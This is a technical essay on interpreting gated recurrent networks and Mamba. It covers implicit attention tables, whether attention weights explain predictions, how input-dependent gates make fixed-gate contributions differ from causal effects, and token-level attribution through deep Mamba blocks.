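An S6 layer receives a vector of $D$ numbers at each step. It treats each of the $D$ places in the vector, called channels, as a separate sequence of single numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and keeps a small state $h_t$ of $N$ numbers for each one:

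$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The diagonal matrix $\bar A_t$ acts as a forget gate, multiplying each entry of the state by a number between 0 and 1. The vector $\bar B_t$ acts as an input gate, and $C_t$ maps the state to one number. The layer computes all three from every channel of the current input vector, without using the previous state. Unlike gates, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ can have negative entries.

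Starting from a state of zero and unrolling as for the additive network gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \tilde\alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar A_k\Big) \bar B_j$$

For three inputs, the whole computation in one channel is

$$
\begin{bmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3 \end{bmatrix} =
\begin{bmatrix}
C_1\bar B_1 & 0 & 0\\
C_2\bar A_2\bar B_1 & C_2\bar B_2 & 0\\
C_3\bar A_3\bar A_2\bar B_1 & C_3\bar A_3\bar B_2 & C_3\bar B_3
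\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3 \end{bmatrix}
$$

This matrix is the channel's implicit attention. Ali and colleagues also approximate each entry as a product of a query that depends on the later position, a key that depends on the earlier one, and a third factor that depends on everything in between. Because of this third factor, an intervening word in Mamba can reduce the weight that a later position gives to an earlier one. A Transformer's $q_i \cdot k_j$ has no such factor.

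The read-out $C_i$ makes Mamba's table more flexible than a single entry of an additive state. Suppose a channel's state has two numbers, where the first never fades and the second halves at each step. Input 1 writes only to the first, with $\bar B_1 = (1, 0)$, and input 2 only to the second, with $\bar B_2 = (0, 1)$. At step 3, a read-out of $(1, 0)$ gives inputs 1 and 2 weights of 1 and 0. A read-out of $(0, 1)$ gives them 0 and 0.5, and one of $(1, -1)$ gives them 1 and −0.5. The layer can change which earlier input has more weight from one step to the next, but the weights may now be negative, unlike attention weights.

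Ali and colleagues tested the tables on a Mamba image classifier, which reads a picture as a sequence of patches. They used three kinds of map:

- Raw attention averages the tables over channels and layers.
- Rollout averages over channels and then multiplies the tables of successive layers together.
- The attribution map also uses gradients, so that it depends on the class the model predicts.

They then ran an erasure test. They blacked out between 10 and 90 per cent of each picture's pixels, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and measured the classifier's accuracy. Unlike the arrows, this tests whether the weights predict how changing the picture affects the classifier.

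By these measures, the maps did about as well as those for a Transformer of similar size when the top-ranked pixels were blacked out first, and worse when the bottom-ranked pixels were. Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to rank models by explainability. Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches, which would lower its accuracy in both tests however good the maps were.

### Adding the convolution and the gate

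S6 is only part of a Mamba block. The input to S6 first passes through a short convolution, which mixes each position with the few before it, and then through an activation function called SiLU. A separate branch computes a gate that multiplies S6's output. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes these parts in the table.

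Each part becomes a matrix. The convolution is a matrix $M$ whose rows hold shifted copies of the same filter. SiLU is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, so one can write it as multiplication by a diagonal matrix $Z$ of sigmoid values. The gate is another diagonal matrix, $W'$. Leaving out the linear maps that mix channels but not positions, the block computes

$$y = W'\,\tilde\alpha\, Z\, M\, x = Hx$$

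and $H$ is the new table. The same approach works for Mamba-2 and for two other recurrent families, Griffin and RWKV.

The equation is exact for a given input, but its treatment of SiLU relies on a convention. Any function that is zero at zero can be written as a multiplier times its input. For example, $\tanh(z)$ is $(\tanh(z)/z)$ times $z$. Treating the multiplier as a fixed weight divides the result among the inputs in proportion to what each adds to $z$. This splits the tanh of 1 + 1 equally between the two inputs, but other conventions are possible. If we apply this convention everywhere, even an unsimplified network can be written as a "weighted sum", so the term does little to distinguish simplified networks.

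The wider table did predict the effect of masking much better. These are the areas under the accuracy curve, in per cent, for small image models:

| Map | Pixels masked first | S6 only | Whole Mamba block | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | highest-ranked (lower is better) | 17.27 | 13.26 | 20.69 |
| Rollout | highest-ranked | 18.81 | 12.83 | 20.59 |
| Attribution | highest-ranked | 16.62 | 11.35 | 15.35 |
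| Raw attention | lowest-ranked (higher is better) | 34.03 | 47.71 | 40.77 |
| Rollout | lowest-ranked | 41.86 | 50.04 | 43.53 |
| Attribution | lowest-ranked | 39.63 | 51.31 | 48.09 |

The fairest comparison is between the two Mamba columns, because both cover pixel rankings for the same kind of model. The raw-attention rows matter most here because that map uses no gradients. Wolf and colleagues also tested language models with about 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on science questions, adding the highest-ranked words first or removing the lowest-ranked first. The improvement was larger when removing words (an error of 1.588 instead of 1.765) than when adding them (0.934 instead of 0.915 for the smaller model, where higher is better).

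The S6 table already described exactly what S6 computes. Its weaker results show that a sum can be exact for one component and still poorly explain the model that contains it.

Wolf and colleagues also measured how well each map matched hand-drawn outlines of the main object. The overlap was 62.5% of the combined area for the full table, 55.8% without the gate, 50.6% without the convolution and 53.2% with S6 alone. Leaving out only the convolution gave a worse match than leaving out the convolution, gate and activation together. But such tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly.

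### From thousands of tables to one

A Transformer layer has a handful of attention tables, but a Mamba layer has one for each channel. A very small image model has 384 channels, while a comparable Transformer has 3 heads, and the language model Falcon-Mamba-7B has 4,096 channels in each layer. That is too many tables to inspect one by one, so every published map depends on some rule for combining them.

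The additive network raises the same problem, and a small example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose two earlier words have these weights in a state with four entries:

| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Largest weight | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Mean weight | 0.275 | 0.6 |
| Length of weight vector | 0.95 | 1.2 |

Lee and colleagues' rule would draw the arrow to A because it is based on the single best-preserved entry. Levy and colleagues' shading measures how much of the word survives overall, so it would make B darker. Both rules summarise the same weights correctly.

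Mamba's weights can be negative, so combining them across channels also requires choosing how to treat their signs. If a word has a weight of 0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another, the average is zero, although the word affects both channels. Taking absolute values avoids this cancellation but loses the direction of each effect. Setting negative values to zero discards part of the sum, so the rest no longer adds up to the layer's output.

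In the 2025 version of their paper, Ali and colleagues compared several rules by how well the maps matched the hand-drawn outlines. With rollout, the overlap was 51.5 per cent when they averaged over channels, 48.7 when they took the maximum and 34.7 when they took the minimum. Multiplying the channels together gave an overlap of 50.5 per cent and the best pixel accuracy of the four (74.0 per cent, against 71.0 for the average). For the attribution map, setting negative scores to zero gave an overlap of 54.2 per cent, keeping them gave 48.7 and taking absolute values gave 48.2.

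On this evidence, the average is a sensible default. But the benchmark scores maps by how well they pick out the object, so choosing a rule by its score means choosing it for producing maps that look right to people. The derivation of $\tilde\alpha$ gives no reason to prefer the average over the maximum.

Displaying the weights also involves such choices. To show that Mamba's tables resemble a Transformer's, Ali and colleagues rescaled the absolute values of Mamba's weights to a common range, while the Transformer's weights had been through a softmax. Both sets of pictures have more long-range links in deeper layers, and that resemblance may well be real. But the pictures don't show which of Mamba's weights were negative or how large any of them were.

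### Whether attention weights explain predictions

Anyone who reads a recurrent network's weights as an attention table faces a dispute over whether such tables explain a model's predictions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace started it in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied text classifiers and question-answering systems in which an attention layer weights the states of a bidirectional LSTM. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Jain and Wallace could also often shuffle the weights, or find a very different set, and get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights lead to the same answer, one cannot present either as the reason for it.

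Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to keep the predictions but change the attention, which was harder than changing it one example at a time. The resulting weights were also less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler classifier. On some of the datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so attention had little to explain there. They also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

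Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith took a middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They removed attention weights from trained classifiers and checked whether the decision changed. Larger weights tended to matter more, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. They concluded that attention is too noisy an indicator of importance to rely on.

Jain and Wallace report a result that favours simplified units: attention weights correlated clearly better with the effect of leaving a word out when the layer beneath the attention processed each word separately than when it ran an LSTM over the text. With an LSTM, a large weight on the fifth word's state applies to a mixture of words, whereas the weights in the first layer of an additive network at least refer to single words.

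Another objection, which applies fully to gated units, is that a weight does not reflect the size of what it multiplies. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues showed this for Transformers in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). The language model BERT gives large attention weights to punctuation and separator symbols, but the value vectors at those positions are small. When they measured the length of each vector after multiplying it by its weight, they found that these positions contributed little.

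In the three-step example, which used a gated unit, a larger content also raised an input's contribution but left its weight unchanged. This is easy to correct in a simplified unit because each input's contribution is a term in the unit's sum. Lee and colleagues, Levy and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all had the contributions available but displayed only the weights.

Ali et al. and Wolf et al. both cite Jain and Wallace's paper, but respond to it only by noting that much of the work on explaining Transformers uses attention anyway. Their masking tests are a better answer because they directly measure how well a map predicts the effect of removing inputs.

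### The first token in Falcon-Mamba-7B

In many Transformers, the first token (a word or piece of a word) of a text receives a large share of the attention, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, report the same pattern in the implicit attention of Falcon-Mamba-7B. In the first layer, the weights are spread fairly evenly. By layer 60, most of the weight at nearly all positions is on the first token.

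The first token can have a large weight even though it has passed through more forgetting steps than any other, which with the gates alone should make its weight among the smallest. Forgetting can be slight, and Mamba's weights also include $\bar B_j$ and $C_i$, which can make an old input's weight large again.

Nguyen and colleagues used 170 texts of 16 tokens each and sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in every layer. For each channel, they averaged the first column of the table and counted a sink if the average exceeded 0.3. The share of channels with a sink rose with depth, and the first token had the highest score.

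Some features of the set-up may make the concentration look stronger than it is. Texts of 16 tokens leave little time for forgetting. As defined, the score also uses raw weights, which need not sum to 1, so a weight of 0.3 does not mean a 30 per cent share. If weights generally grew in deeper layers, more channels would pass the threshold.

The displayed tables do pass through a softmax, but normalised tables also favour early positions. If every position spread its attention equally over itself and all earlier ones, the first column of a 16-token table would average 0.21 and the last 0.06. But this effect is the same at every depth, so it cannot explain why the first column darkens from layer to layer.

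They explain this mathematically, treating depth as continuous time and each token's vector as a point moving on a sphere. For a simplified model in which all channels share the same step size and rate of forgetting, and under some further conditions, they prove that almost every starting arrangement ends with every vector pointing in the first token's direction or exactly opposite to it. The closer a real model came to that limit, the less it would matter which position received the weight, because all positions would carry nearly the same vector, up to sign.

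Someone who reads a late-layer map of this model as a list of important words would therefore conclude, for text after text, that the first word mattered most. A column that is dark for every text reflects how the model generally behaves and reveals very little about a particular text. Comparing a map with the average map over many other texts would remove some of this pattern. Multiplying the weights by their inputs would show whether the first token also contributes a lot or, like BERT's punctuation marks, contributes little despite its large weight. Nguyen and colleagues report neither analysis, nor do they report how replacing the first token affects the model's predictions.

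## When the weights themselves depend on the inputs

The weights depend on the inputs, which is a larger objection to the second premise than the disagreement over how to display them. The unrolled sum is only a fixed-gate decomposition, meaning that it splits the state with every gate held at its value for one particular sequence. An input's contribution to that sum can differ in size, and even in sign, from the effect of changing the input and recomputing the gates. This can happen with a sequence of only two numbers.

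### Two inputs to a twin-gated unit

Take the twin-gated unit of Zhang and colleagues, with a single entry in its state, both weights equal to 1 and a starting state of 0. The update is then

$$h_t = \sigma(x_t + h_{t-1})\,x_t + \sigma(x_t - h_{t-1})\,h_{t-1}$$

where the first sigmoid is the input gate and the second is the forget gate. For the inputs 2 and 0,

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \sigma(2)\times 2 = 0.8808 \times 2 = 1.762\\
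h_2 &= \sigma(1.762)\times 0 + \sigma(-1.762)\times 1.762 = 0 + 0.1466 \times 1.762 = 0.258
\end{aligned}
$$

The first input has a weight of 0.8808 × 0.1466, or about 0.129, and a content of 2, so it contributes 0.258. The second has a large weight, 0.853, but a content of 0. The decomposition therefore attributes the whole final state to the first input and none of it to the second. But if we skip the second input, the state stays at 1.762, so processing that input removed about 85 per cent of what the unit had stored.

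Whether the second input should get zero credit depends on what we mean by the absence of an input. If absence means an input of zero, zero credit is correct, because the second input is already zero and replacing it with the baseline changes nothing. But in this unit, a step with an input of zero is different from no step at all, because the gates still operate and the unit still forgets. Replacing a word's vector with zeros is therefore different from deleting the word from the sentence, which removes the step.

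The disagreement does not depend on this choice, though. If the inputs are 2 and 1 instead, the final state is 1.50, with contributions of 0.56 and 0.94. Setting the second input to zero lowers the state to 0.26, a drop of 1.24, well above that input's contribution. The extra 0.30 comes from the forget gate, which is 0.32 when the second input is 1 but only 0.15 when it is zero, so more of the first input survives in the original case. Setting only the first input to zero lowers the state by 0.77. The two drops add up to 2.01, more than the entire state, since effects measured one at a time need not add up to the state the way contributions do by construction.

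The direction can be wrong too. Keep the second input at 0 and vary the first:

| First input | State after step 1 | Forget gate at step 2 | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.325 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.147 | 0.258 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 0.054 | 0.155 |

In every row, the first input's contribution is positive and equals the whole final state. Yet above about 1.55, increasing the first input lowers the final state, because a larger stored value closes the forget gate at the next step. Raising the first input from 2 to 3 lowers the final state to 0.155. If the gates were frozen at their values for an input of 2, the same change would raise it to 0.387.

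The decomposition correctly shows what the state is made of. The 0.258 is what remains of the first input, and none of it came from the second. But the decomposition is misleading about how changing either input would alter the state. It also omits the operation the unit performed at the second step, which was to overwrite its old value with a new one that happened to be zero. That operation is visible only in the gate values, 0.853 for the input gate and 0.147 for the forget gate.

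The example also shows that the sum supports Lee and colleagues' claim about which inputs contributed most to a state, but not Zhang and colleagues' claim about which words affect it. The sum gives each input's contribution, not its effect.

### What the weight leaves out of the slope

Zhang and Sennrich work out how the state of their lightweight network responds to a small change in the previous state. Their purpose was to show that gradients need not vanish or explode in training, but the formula also shows what the decomposition omits. If the tanh is replaced by the identity, it is

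$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = f_t + \sigma'_i \circ v_t - \sigma'_f \circ h_{t-1}$$

where $v_t$ is the content vector and $\sigma'_i$ and $\sigma'_f$ are the slopes of the sigmoids in the input and forget gates. The forget gate $f_t$ is the only one of the three terms that appears in the unrolled sum. The second term is there because a larger old state opens the input gate and lets in more of the new content. The third is there because a larger old state also closes the forget gate.

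With all weights equal to 1, this version of the lightweight unit has the same update as the twin-gated example. At the second step, for the inputs 2 and 0, the three terms are 0.147, 0 and −0.220, so the slope is −0.074. A small increase in the stored value therefore lowers the next state, even though the forget gate is always positive.

The same thing happens in any sum whose coefficients depend on the inputs. If $s = \sum_j \theta_j(x)\,x_j$, then

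$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} = \theta_i(x) + \sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial \theta_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the slope only if the remaining terms vanish or cancel.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from this kind of sum. They take a linear regression, which people can interpret because each coefficient gives the contribution of one recognisable feature, and let a neural network compute the coefficients from the input. Without further constraints, they remark, the result is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network. Their remedy is to make the coefficients vary slowly around each input. During training they add a penalty which, in the simplest case, is the size of the gap between the model's actual gradient and its coefficients:

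$$\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x) \rVert$$

Another setting controls how much accuracy the training may give up to reduce this gap. The coefficients can still differ greatly between distant inputs. They only have to be stable near each input, so that the model behaves like a linear model there.

Lee and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Zhang and Sennrich all trained their networks without such a penalty, so their training did not push the weights towards the slopes. The penalty might also help less with language than with measurements, because replacing one word with another is a jump between vectors, and stability in a small neighbourhood guarantees little about the effect of a jump.

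Exact sums of this kind are also easy to obtain. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, derives one for whole Transformers, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, without altering their parameters or predictions. The method freezes the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers and the non-linear part of each activation function, which leaves one matrix for each token of the text. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision.

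These matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input for which Golden computed them, not at nearby inputs, so each new text needs a new set. They can still be informative. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions correspond to words about bridges and the local geography. But even an unsimplified Transformer has such a sum, so any advantage of the simplified units must come from something else, such as coefficients that are short products of gates, or content vectors that each depend on one input.

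### What the coefficients read

How much an input's contribution can differ from its effect depends on what the unit uses to compute its coefficients. The units fall into three groups.

The additive, twin-gated and lightweight networks compute their gates from the current input and the previous state. The 2018 version of the SRU does too, but each entry of a gate uses only the matching entry of the previous state. An input's contribution then depends on earlier inputs, because the state they produced helps set the input gate, and on later inputs through the forget gates. Changing a single word can therefore alter every term in the sum.

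In a second group, which includes the first version of the SRU, the coefficients depend only on the current input. *Training RNNs as Fast as CNNs* (Lei and Zhang, 2017) gave the SRU the same update as Balduzzi and Ghifary's unit, $c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\circ W x_t$, with a forget gate computed only from $x_t$. The minGRU also belongs to this group, as does a single S6 layer in Mamba if we ignore the short convolution before it. An input's contribution in these units depends only on that input and later ones.

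This makes the effect of an input much easier to calculate. Because no later gate reads the state, skipping input $j$ leaves all the later gates as they were. The difference that the input made to the state at step $t$ is therefore

$$f_{j+1}\circ\cdots\circ f_t \circ \big(\, i_j\circ \tilde c_j \;-\; (1-f_j)\circ c_{j-1}\big)$$

The first term in the brackets gives the input's contribution, and the second gives what the input erased, reduced by the same later forgetting. An input's effect is therefore what it wrote minus what it erased, but the decomposition includes only what it wrote. In the SRU and the minGRU, the two gates sum to 1, so the brackets reduce to $(1-f_j)\circ(\tilde c_j - c_{j-1})$. Skipping a word whose content matches what the state already holds then has no effect, however large the word's contribution.

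When a unit's gates depend on the state, this formula holds only for the most recent input, because skipping an earlier input changes the later gates. For the twin-gated example, the formula gives 0 − 0.853 × 1.762, or −1.50, which is the drop from 1.762 to 0.258.

Even when the gates depend only on the current input, an input's weight in the state can differ from the slope of the state with respect to that input. For example, Lei and Zhang's unit with one entry, weights of 1 and no offsets has a final state of 0.119 after inputs of 2 and then 0. Raising the first input to 3 lowers the final state to 0.071, because the larger input opens the forget gate further and so closes the input gate that scales that same input.

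The third group has coefficients that don't depend on the inputs. In a fixed linear system, $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, the contribution of input $j$ is $A^{t-j} B x_j$, which depends on that input and on how long ago it arrived. Setting the input to zero removes exactly this amount from the state. Deleting the step also moves all the earlier inputs one step closer, so even here one has to specify the kind of removal. State-space models had fixed coefficients before Mamba.

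| Coefficients read | Examples | A contribution depends on | Changing an input alters the contributions of |
|---|---|---|---|
| the state and the current input | additive, twin-gated and lightweight networks, SRU of 2018 | all inputs so far | any input, earlier or later |
| the current input | SRU of 2017, minGRU, one S6 layer | that input and later ones | that input and earlier ones |
| nothing | fixed linear systems | that input and its distance | that input only |

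A designer who cared only about tracing would choose the last row, but the dependence on inputs contributes much of what these models can do. Lee and colleagues conclude from their results that "the gates are doing more of the computational work than previously understood". If so, a decomposition that takes the gates as given leaves out much of the computation. Zhang and Sennrich report that making the gates depend on the previous state was crucial to what their model could do, and they note that the second version of the SRU also moved in this direction.

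### The input-switched affine network

One network in the second group was designed for interpretability from the beginning, and its designers analysed it more thoroughly than anyone had analysed the gated units. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, gave each possible input symbol its own matrix and its own offset vector. The update is

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

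When the network reads the letter "a", it multiplies its state by the "a" matrix and adds the "a" vector. It has no gates, sigmoid or tanh. The recurrence is non-linear only because the matrix and vector depend on the current symbol. The main model reads text of 26 letters and the space, so it has 27 matrices, each acting on a state of 216 numbers.

To predict the next character, the network applies one more linear map to the state. This gives a score for each character, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because everything before the softmax is linear once the text is given, the logits split exactly:

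$$l_t = b_{ro} + \sum_{s=0}^{t} \kappa_s^t, \qquad \kappa_s^t = W_{ro}\, W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}}\cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s}$$

Here $W_{ro}$ and $b_{ro}$ belong to the final map, $\kappa_s^t$ is the contribution of the character at step $s$, and the term for $s = 0$ comes from a learned starting state. The offset vector $b_{x_s}$ corresponds to the content vector, and the later matrices correspond to the forget gates.

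These matrices mix the entries of the state, a problem Balduzzi and Ghifary raised about unrolling a plain linear network. Foerster and colleagues avoid much of this problem by tracing each contribution to the logits, where each entry represents a particular character.

The formula for $\kappa_s^t$ contains the character at step $s$ and all the characters after it, because each new character's matrix multiplies every earlier contribution. It contains none of the characters before step $s$, so a string makes the same contributions whether the network starts reading it from a zero state or after other text. In an LSTM, what a string adds depends on the network's state when it starts reading the string.

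#### "Revenue" or "reverse"

Foerster and colleagues demonstrate the split on a text that begins "annual reve". The next letter could be "n", for "revenue", or "r", for "reverse". The contributions from "reve" and the space before it favour "r", but adding those from "annual" makes "n" more likely.

The contributions of "reve" do not depend on what came before, so resetting the state to zero just before it would remove exactly the contributions of "annual" and the starting state, and leave the rest unchanged. In this case, the contributions therefore also describe the effect of removing the earlier inputs. This works for any unit whose coefficients depend only on the current input, but only when one removes everything up to some point. Cutting a word out of the middle of a sentence would also remove its matrices, and with them the transformations they apply to everything earlier.

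Contributions can also be added up by word. When the network predicts the letters of "than", the words "was" and "higher" both contribute strongly. Removing the contribution of "was" makes the prediction less confident, and removing both contributions makes it much less confident.

On average, the size of a contribution shrinks exponentially with distance, at a fast rate over the first ten characters or so and a slower rate after that. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the fast rate reflects the loss of information within a word and the slow rate the loss across words and sentences. When they limited the network to the most recent contributions, its predictions improved rapidly as the number of contributions rose from zero to ten and then levelled off, which fits the fast rate.

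Another of their measurements shows why the dependence on later inputs matters. They set the contributions of all characters except the space to zero. More than three letters into a word, the network's prediction error was still below one bit per character. The space's contribution helps predict the fifth letter of the following word only because the matrices of the intervening letters have transformed it. The formula credits the space with this success, which is misleading because the information came from those letters.

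#### A counter for brackets

In a second experiment, Foerster and colleagues worked out the entire procedure that a small network with 35 hidden units had learned. The input was a string of round and square brackets mixed with a filler character. The network had to report how deeply each type of bracket was nested, from 0 to 5, with a delay of one step so that it would need a memory.

The raw matrices were unreadable. But a network whose steps are all linear computes the same thing when its state is rewritten in different coordinates, which is not true once a tanh acts on each entry separately. Linear regression gave coordinates in which nearly all the numbers were zero and each state had four active entries. Two marked the current nesting levels, one for each type of bracket, and two marked the levels at the previous step, which the network was about to output.

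The matrix for an opening square bracket moved the mark for square brackets up one place, to a maximum of 5, and left the mark for round brackets where it was. The matrix for a closing bracket moved the mark back down. Another part of the matrix copied the current levels into the section used to compute the output. Only 24 of the 35 dimensions had any noticeable effect.

This is a full account of a procedure, though for a very small task, and it comes from reading the matrices rather than the contributions, which could hardly have provided it. An idealised counter could keep its count purely by moving a mark, with all offset vectors equal to zero. Every bracket's contribution would then be zero, and the decomposition would attribute the whole state to the starting state, where the mark came from, even though the brackets alone determine the count. The contributions would miss the inputs'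 effect in the same way for a unit that flipped the sign of its state to track whether the number of ones so far was odd.

#### How well it predicts

Foerster and colleagues compared their network with others on Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text, for three limits on the number of parameters. The scores are in bits per character:

| Network | 80,000 parameters | 320,000 | 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
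| Plain recurrent network | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| GRU | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Input-switched | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |

The input-switched network matches the LSTM at the largest size but is the worst of the four at the smallest. On the Billion Word Benchmark, a far larger collection with a wider range of characters, it needed 1.36 bits at best, nearly a quarter more than the 1.1 needed by an LSTM of similar size.

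The network also did worse than the LSTM when the symbols were pairs of characters, with 3.55 bits per pair against 3.4 at about 1.3 million parameters. Each of the 729 possible pairs needs its own matrix, so the state has to shrink from 216 numbers to about 40 to keep the same number of parameters. With a 216-number state, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need more than two billion parameters for the matrices alone. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that word-level models would need some additional technique.

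They also trained a linear network that used the same matrix for every character, so its coefficients did not depend on the input. It scored 3.1 bits per character at any size, barely better than the 3.3 of a naive Bayes model, which treats each earlier character as a separate piece of evidence. Adding a non-linear output stage improved this to 2.15. Using a matrix specific to each character, with a linear output stage, brought it to 1.58. Switching matrices therefore accounts for about half of the original 3.1 bits, and splitting the logits into contributions takes that switching as given.

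### Where the stored content came from

A defender of the simplified units can reply that the fixed-gate decomposition still shows where the current content of the state came from. In the two-step example, what remains in the state did come from the first input. This is useful for finding out whether a state still holds anything from a particular sentence, and a single run of the network is enough to trace every input.

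The reply is sound, but people often want to know more. Researchers at Anthropic encountered this limitation with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features inside a Transformer influence one another. A feature here is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a name. To keep the influences linear, the researchers had frozen the attention weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes what this left out.

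One of their prompts mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, continues with "Sally". The frozen graph correctly shows a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one, but it does not explain why the model attended to that word rather than another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model picked out B as correct. They write that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

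Kamath and colleagues therefore explained the weights as well. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a query and a key. Each is a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of query and key features. For the first prompt, the important pairs showed that the model was attending to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. The method explains the score at each position, but does not directly explain how the positions compete in the softmax.

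Gates can be traced to past inputs in a similar way. Inside the sigmoid, a gate adds a term from the current input to a linear function of the previous state, and in a twin-gated network that state is itself a sum of contributions from earlier inputs. The quantity inside the sigmoid can therefore be split between the inputs if the earlier gates are held fixed. At the second step of the example, the forget gate is σ(0 − 1.762), and the −1.762 comes entirely from the first input. The first input therefore caused its own erasure, though a larger second input would have prevented it. Dividing the sigmoid's output between the inputs still requires a convention. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one that credits changes in gates as well as in stored values, so that the scores add up to the measured effect of masking.

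Without such additions, contributions and effects agree under conditions that depend on what the coefficients read:

- In a fixed linear system, they agree whenever one sets an input, or any group of inputs, to zero.
- If the coefficients read only the current input, they agree when one wipes the state at some point, which removes everything read until then. For a single input, the contribution has to be corrected by what that input erased.
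- If the gates read the state, agreement is in general only approximate, and it requires that the change barely moves the gates. That is most likely where the gates are close to 0 or 1, since the sigmoid is nearly flat there, and where the values they multiply are small.

The units of Lee and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues fall under the last condition. Whether it holds in a trained network has to be tested.

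## Carrying the attribution through a deep network to its output

The contributions traced so far end at one layer's state. The third premise extends them to the network's output. This extension is exact for the input-switched network of Foerster and colleagues, because that network has a single layer and one linear map from its state to the logits. Most networks in use are deeper. A Mamba language model with 370 million parameters, for example, has 48 layers, each with other operations around its recurrence.

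### Where the exact sum breaks

Around its convolution, SiLU activation, recurrence and output gate, a Mamba block has a linear map at each end, and it adds the result to the vector it started from. That running total, called the residual stream, is what the next block reads. Linear maps and additions leave a sum of contributions intact. The other parts affect it as follows:

| Component | What it does | Effect on the sum |
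|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | adds scaled copies of the last few positions | still exact, but each term now covers several neighbouring tokens |
| SiLU after the convolution | bends the mixed total | breaks: no unique way to divide the result between the neighbours |
| Recurrence | scales and adds | exact with the coefficients held fixed |
| Output gate | multiplies by values computed at the reading position | exact with the gate held fixed, but no input gets credit for setting the gate |
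| Normalisation | divides a vector by a measure of its size | exact with the divisor held fixed, although every term influences it |
| Later blocks | repeat all of this on vectors that are already mixtures | exact over positions within a block at best, no longer over words |
| Final softmax | turns logits into probabilities that compete | breaks, so most methods stop at the logits |

The SiLU causes the same trouble as the tanh in an LSTM's content vector, though only within a window of about four tokens. Suppose "not" and "good" each contribute 1 to the convolution's sum. SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(1) is 0.73, so the two words taken separately account for only 1.46. If they contribute 2 and −2 instead, the true output is 0, but the separate outputs add up to 1.52.

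Depth raises a different difficulty, because by the second block the vector at position 3 no longer represents word 3 alone. Suppose 60 per cent of it came from word 3 and 40 per cent from word 1, and that position 3 then contributes 10 to a later state. If everything in between is linear, word 3 should be credited with 6 and word 1 with 4, but a method that tracks only positions credits word 3 with all 10.

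One can always restore an exact sum by freezing more of the network, as Golden did for whole Transformers. Tests are needed to show whether the resulting scores still predict anything about the output.

### LaTIM: splitting a whole layer by token

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, split the output of a complete Mamba block, and not just its state, into one vector for each token:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} T_i(x_j), \qquad T_i(x_j) = W_o^\top\,(Z_i \circ v_{i\leftarrow j})$$

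Here $v_{i\leftarrow j}$ is what token $j$ adds to the recurrence's output at position $i$, $Z_i$ is the output gate at that position, and $W_o$ is the block's last linear map. The convolution copies token $j$ into a few positions, and $v_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the sum of what token $j$'s share of each one contributes.

The SiLU prevents this from being exact, so they needed a function that behaves like SiLU but whose outputs on the parts add up to its output on the whole. They tried linear and quadratic approximations around zero, but applying SiLU to each token's part separately and adding the results, as in the calculation with "not" and "good", had the smallest error in every layer. Mamba-2 also has a normalisation step after the output gate, where they hold the scale fixed and do not assign the offset to any token.

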